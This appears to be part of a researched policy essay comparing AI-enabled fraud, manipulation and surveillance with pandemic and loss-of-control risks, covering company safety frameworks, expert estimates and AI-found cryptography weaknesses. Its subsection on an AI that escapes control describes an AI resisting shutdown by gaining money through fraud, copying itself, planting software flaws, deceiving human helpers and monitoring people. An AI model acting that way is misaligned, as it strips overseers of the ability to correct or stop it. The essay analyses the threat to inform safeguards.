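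Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to the risks it covers five months after OpenAI dropped it and two months after the EU code listed it. A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to the point of causing severe harm. Google calls the research on this "nascent". It doesn't recommend tighter security for such models than for those that help with hacking, partly because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself.

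Anthropic's record on hacking is the least consistent. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the company's voluntary policy had only ever listed cyber operations as something to keep assessing, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped them without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have concluded that such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Yet in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would require developers to test for four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations.

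Anthropic has acted despite the missing threshold. It has extended its safeguards to cover attempts to break widely used cryptography, as it explains in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*. On 30 November 2026, it announced a delay of about six weeks to its latest model, and Amodei said the delay could grow if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delayed release, meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes delayed training. Anthropic chose to delay and hadn't promised to in advance, so it could choose differently next time.

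OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had reached "Critical", a formal level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching the level triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. But OpenAI can change its own rules, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was already rewriting the framework in August.

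Another weakness of Google's framework is that Google may decide that releasing a model adds little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. That may be true for each release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the safety standard for all of them.

None of the company frameworks has a threshold for fraud. The frameworks suit harms that happen all at once, whereas most fraud consists of a very large number of small harms. OpenAI's legal framework, for example, gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as examples of severe harm. Losses in the FBI complaints that mentioned AI averaged about $40,000, so the number of complaints could grow a hundredfold without any single case coming close to $1 billion.

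Surveillance has never been a category in any of the three companies' voluntary frameworks. The EU code could cover it under a broader duty. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But it would be up to the developer to identify surveillance as one of them. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also applies to model developers rather than to AI systems, and a surveillance system gets much of its power from cameras and databases that the developer never sees.

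Developers could still test their models for some surveillance abilities. Lermen and colleagues measured how often an AI agent correctly identified the person behind a pseudonymous account, and a company could set a threshold for that ability, as it does for hacking. It could then limit who may run such searches on its servers, but a ministry with an open-weight model and its own computers could run them without the company's permission.

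## How the three harms compare with catastrophic risks

Two of the most discussed catastrophic risks from AI are an engineered pandemic, in which someone uses AI to help make a more dangerous pathogen, and loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Either could kill a large part of humanity. A single case of fraud, manipulation or surveillance usually does much less damage, but all three are already happening, and each could contribute to a catastrophe.

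### Five measures

| | Cybercrime | Mass manipulation | Pervasive surveillance | Engineered pandemic | Loss of control over AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | Happening now | Attempts common, large effects unproven | Happening in some countries | No known case | No known case |
| Severity | Mostly lost money and disrupted services | Up to a changed government | Lost freedom, sometimes detention | Possibly many millions of deaths | Up to human extinction |
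| Speed | Hours to months | Weeks to years | Years | Weeks to months | Disputed |
| Reversibility | Partial | Beliefs often recover, election results stand for years | Laws can change, leaked records stay leaked | Outbreaks end, deaths are permanent | Possibly none |
| Ease of observation | Fairly good | Poor | Poor from outside | Good, though the origin may be unclear | Poor if the AI hides it |

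Complaints and police records show how common fraud is, but estimates of the catastrophic risks depend mainly on expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel of 272 experts who estimated, in late 2025, how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. The experts gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. If companies and governments took no new measures, the average estimate was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power, about 17% for AI with unintended goals and 13% for false information. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the first three fell to 12%, 11% and 9%.

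These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the panel defined catastrophe broadly. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would count. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, so five years at that rate would pass $100 billion without any single event that people would call a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel's category of weapons and cyberattacks also combines hacking with biological weapons, so we can't tell from its 21% which is the greater danger. And each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field, which they may have chosen because they already thought those risks were serious.

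Severity is hard to compare across different kinds of harm. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, and a pathogen designed to spread and kill could be worse. Surveillance may kill few people directly but take away the freedom of hundreds of millions. Saeri and colleagues classed both global authoritarian lock-in and a million deaths as catastrophes, but conceded that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths in severity.

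A slow harm leaves more time to respond, but only if somebody notices it. A pandemic spreads within weeks and fills hospitals, so governments soon know they have to act. A surveillance system can grow for ten years through purchases that each look minor, and by then its critics may be afraid to complain.

### Why people rank equal risks differently

Suppose a country is certain to lose $10 billion to fraud every year. It also has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Then

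expected yearly harm = probability × loss

expected loss from fraud = 1 × $10 billion = $10 billion

expected loss from the disaster = 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

Someone who cares only about expected dollars should worry about the two equally, but there are good reasons to give either one priority.

The main reason to prioritise the disaster is that a loss a thousand times larger may be more than a thousand times worse. A country can lose $10 billion a year and still have working courts, banks and hospitals, but a $10 trillion loss could destroy the institutions it needs to recover. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, which matters enormously to people who give moral weight to those lives. A country can learn from this year's fraud how to reduce next year's, but it may have only one chance to prevent the disaster.

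People who put fraud first can point out that nobody knows whether the one-in-1,000 figure is right. The expected loss is $100 million if the true chance is one in 100,000 and $100 billion if it is one in 100. Fraud also has identifiable victims now, and some people think we owe more to them than to the possible victims of an event that will probably never happen. At one in 1,000 a year, the country has a 90% chance of avoiding the disaster for a century.

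Where to spend money also depends on how much of each harm the spending would prevent, not just on the harm's size. For example, fraud and a possible disaster might each have an expected cost of $10 billion a year. If $1 billion would prevent a fifth of the fraud but only a twentieth of the disaster risk, spending it on fraud would save an expected $2 billion a year instead of $0.5 billion.

### When shared systems fail together

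A thousand separate frauds harm a thousand households, but the banks stay open and the police keep working. Damage is much more dangerous when it happens everywhere at once. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals loses its computers on 1% of days. If these failures are independent, about ten hospitals are down on a typical day, and nearby hospitals can take their urgent patients. If every hospital relies on the same component, and that component fails on 1% of days, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 hospitals fail together on one day in 100.

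In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It was an accident with a known cause, and most organisations recovered within days. An attacker could try to hit power, communications and payments at the same time and then obstruct the repairs.

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital information secret and shows who sent it, is among the most widely shared components. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, cars and city power grids among the things cryptography protects. An attacker who could defeat a common cryptographic method might read private traffic or send a fake software update that computers accept as genuine.

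On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and don't affect the official post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

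Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, separates these undisclosed findings, which concern older methods, from work Anthropic had already published. The published work describes theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, but the weaknesses aren't serious enough for people to stop using them. Neither the companies nor the government has said which standards the undisclosed findings affect, or whether the findings weaken those standards or break them completely.

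Outsiders have tried to work out what was discovered. After being briefed, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the problem affects RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect much of today's web. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security specialist Filippo Valsorda inferred from official guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack a common type of elliptic curve without a quantum computer. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve had been "broken", but cryptographers use this word more loosely than most people do.

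A method can be broken in their sense and still be safe for now. Suppose an attack was supposed to take 2^128 steps and somebody finds one that takes 2^100. The method is then about 270 million times weaker than its designers promised, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to break it. These numbers are invented, and the real attack could be much better or worse.

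The reassurance is plausible, but we shouldn't count it as several independent opinions. The companies have an interest in calming the public and continuing their research, and the agencies reached their view in consultation with them. British officials also see "no immediate threat" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), but they may be relying on the same briefings. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change their methods quickly.

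Replacing cryptography takes years, so it can be urgent even when there is "no immediate threat". Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own migration by several years, to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods, but note that "American labs are not the only research labs". Open-weight models have been only months behind the best public models on hacking tests. Others may take longer to match the unreleased models that found these weaknesses, but many hospitals and local governments will also take longer to migrate than an AI company.

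Some of the damage to secrecy may already be irreversible. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Better cryptography will protect future messages but not copies that someone has already stored.

The repair also carries risks. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Soghoian worries that other organisations will panic, rush similar changes without enough testing and take important systems offline.

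The episode supports one part of the argument for this route, which is that a single mathematical discovery can expose an enormous number of systems at once. But as far as is publicly known, defenders found the weaknesses first, and a replacement already exists. A catastrophe would also require an attacker who wanted to cause one. A thief who can forge bank transfers needs the banks to stay open, and a spy who can read everyone's messages has good reason to keep that ability secret.

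### Rule that nobody can end

Lock-in is a political or social state that is very hard to reverse once reached. Dictatorships have usually ended because people organised against them, soldiers or officials changed sides, the ruler died without a secure successor, or a foreign army intervened. Surveillance mainly helps a ruler against the first two, by identifying organisers and disloyal officials early. Manipulation could reduce the number of people who want change, especially if the state controls every AI assistant people are allowed to use.

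The history of East Germany gives some reason for doubt. Its secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informers, in a country of 16 million, but the regime still collapsed in 1989. The secret police knew a great deal about the opposition, but they couldn't fix the economy or bring in Soviet troops, and officials weren't willing to order a massacre. AI could make a difference if it replaced people who might refuse such orders, which is a larger change than helping the secret police read more files.

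We can also ask how much more secure a dictatorship would have to become. In the study of dictatorships described earlier, slightly under 3% collapsed each year. If the yearly chance of collapse stays constant,

years until collapse is as likely as not ≈ 0.69 / yearly chance of collapse

If an autocracy has a 3% chance of ending each year, it has about a 50% chance of ending within 23 years. If surveillance halved the annual chance, that period would be 46 years, which is long enough to ruin many lives but not permanent. For the period to reach about 700 years, the annual chance would have to fall to 0.1%, a thirtyfold reduction. Nothing in the research on autocracies shows an effect nearly that large, though its data comes from before modern language models.

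When manipulation and surveillance are combined, manipulation seems to be the weaker part. In experiments, its effects faded within months, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion achieved little. But nobody has tested what happens when people hear one side from every source for ten years and know that the state is recording their objections.

### Seizing power with fewer people

A small group that wants to take over a country has to persuade many others to cooperate. Soldiers must obey, officials must keep the tax system running, and technicians must keep the power on. Their ability to refuse is one of the main protections against a coup. Saeri and colleagues describe an argument that AI could weaken people's power to resist more generally, because strikes, boycotts and votes will have less force if governments and companies need less human labour and thinking.

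Such a group could use hacking to disable its rivals' communications, manipulation to confuse the public about who was in charge, and surveillance to find the people organising resistance. A group inside a leading AI company or a government might also have models that nobody else could use.

The panel's 18% for centralised power also covers an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of a coup. For now, competition offers some protection against a coup, because several companies have models of similar ability and open-weight models aren't far behind. To seize power, a group would need a larger lead or have to act before the others caught up. It would also need physical force, or control over the people who have it.

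Restricting powerful models to keep them from criminals could give such a group a larger lead. The cryptographic findings raise a similar problem, because publishing the methods could help attackers, while keeping them secret leaves a few companies and agencies with knowledge that could let them read other people's messages. Soghoian describes a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' cryptography research and wanted a "first look" at any future findings. The agency protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it would have reasons both to fix a flaw and to keep it secret.

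### An AI system that escapes control

The same abilities would help an AI system that was trying to avoid shutdown. In their 2024 *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how such a system might gain people's trust, acquire money, influence important decision-makers and copy itself to servers around the world. It could also plant flaws in the software it writes and exploit them later.

Each step resembles something a criminal already does. To copy itself, the system would have to break into computers or rent them, and it could get money for rent through fraud. It would need people for tasks that software can't do, and it could deceive them about whom they were working for, as the Russian influence operation described earlier did with its local staff. With access to cameras and messages, it could find out if somebody was planning to switch it off.

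The incidents in OpenAI's and AISI's tests, described earlier, are early evidence of some of these abilities, but neither shows a model trying to gain lasting independence. An escaped system would have to avoid detection for months while people looked for it. It would also need a goal that made escape worthwhile, and a test of hacking skill doesn't measure a model's goals.

Tests of AI systems' hacking and persuasion skills are useful for assessing the risks of both crime and loss of control, but the safeguards differ. A company can ban a criminal's account, but this doesn't work against a system that has escaped its control. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help either if the model itself is choosing what to do. Better security on the computers that criminals or an escaped system would need to attack helps in both cases.

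Bengio and colleagues also point out that an AI system needn't seize influence if people hand it over. A company that checks every decision its AI makes may lose business to one that doesn't. If enough companies and governments stop checking, people could lose control without any break-in.

### How the harms feed one another

Surveillance creates collections of data that hackers want. In 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into American phone companies and reached the systems that police use for court-ordered wiretaps. Criminals can also use stolen records for phishing or blackmail.

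Crime also creates support for surveillance. In 2022, the Philippines passed a law requiring people to register their SIM cards under their real names, partly to stop text-message scams. The requirement stayed in place even though the scams continued. A government that wants more surveillance can use manipulation to exaggerate the threat of fraud.

Distrust can strengthen or weaken these effects. People who have heard about cloned voices may hang up on a scammer imitating their grandson, which reduces fraud. They may also hang up on the bank when it calls to warn them about a real theft, or dismiss a genuine recording of a politician as a fake. We don't know how strong most of these links are. The link from personal data to manipulation, for instance, may be weaker than it looks, since personalisation added little to AI's persuasiveness in experiments.

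### Damage that builds up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, in which one sudden event destroys humanity or its prospects, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't withstand a further shock. In her example, set in 2040, manipulation has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, automation has left many people unemployed, and criminals have been breaking into household devices for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack causes blackouts on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and countries that no longer trust one another go to war.

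Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a collapse could spread everywhere, as the disruption from COVID-19 did. But the pandemic also suggests that interconnection can help countries recover. It disrupted almost every country at once, yet most supply chains and economies recovered within a few years, partly because countries could share vaccines and goods.

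Whether damage accumulates depends on how fast society repairs it. Suppose new harms add the same number of points of damage each year, while society repairs a fixed share of the total. The damage then settles at

new damage per year / share repaired per year

If society suffers 5 points of damage a year and repairs 10% of the total each year, damage levels off at 50, below an assumed collapse threshold of 80. If the share repaired then falls to 5%, damage rises towards 100 and passes 80 after about 18 years, even though new damage stays at 5 points a year. On this view, fraud, manipulation and surveillance are most dangerous when they weaken the institutions that repair damage, such as courts, elections and a free press.

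The scenario is a thought experiment and gives no probability. It also includes engineered pathogens and an economic crisis, so it doesn't show that the three harms could cause a collapse by themselves. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a more modest claim, which is easier to defend, that present harms can make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. For example, people who no longer believe health officials may refuse a vaccine, and a pathogen would then kill more of them.

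Kasirzadeh thinks the two types of risk call for different kinds of oversight. Preventing sudden catastrophe requires central control over the most advanced AI, somewhat like the control of nuclear weapons. Limiting accumulating damage requires many bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, because a bank regulator and an election commission may each see only part of the problem.

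### Whether extreme risks distract from present ones

Critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is harming now. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version of this argument, by Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Another version is that warnings about superhuman AI make the technology look more impressive and attract investment.

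*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the second version. ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. But the paper accepts that technology executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of whether warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned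 them more. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be ‘either-or’", the University of Zurich reported.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on pandemics can't spend the same month on fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation an open question.

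People may also be less interested in extinction than the critics fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, and jobs and children the most. Campaigners who care most about extreme risks may therefore have a practical reason to talk about present ones. Some experts don't accept the division between present and catastrophic risks. A respondent to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow damage to society.

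In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues also reject the choice between addressing present risks and future ones, because the two often share causes and solutions. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes a similar view. The case of an escaped AI system shows that this view is right about computer security and about tests for hacking and manipulation.

Some measures, however, reduce one risk while increasing another. Monitoring what people ask their chatbots may help a company catch someone designing a pathogen, but it also creates a record of millions of people's private questions. Whether someone accepts this trade-off may depend on whether they fear a pandemic or a surveillance state more.

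AI companies' safety frameworks set no thresholds for fraud or surveillance, which is some evidence that a focus on extreme events can affect what institutions do. We can't tell whether this focus distracts companies from fraud and surveillance, because without the fear of catastrophe they might have published no frameworks at all. One test would be whether companies spend less on stopping fraud after they add a new catastrophic risk to their frameworks, but they don't publish those budgets.
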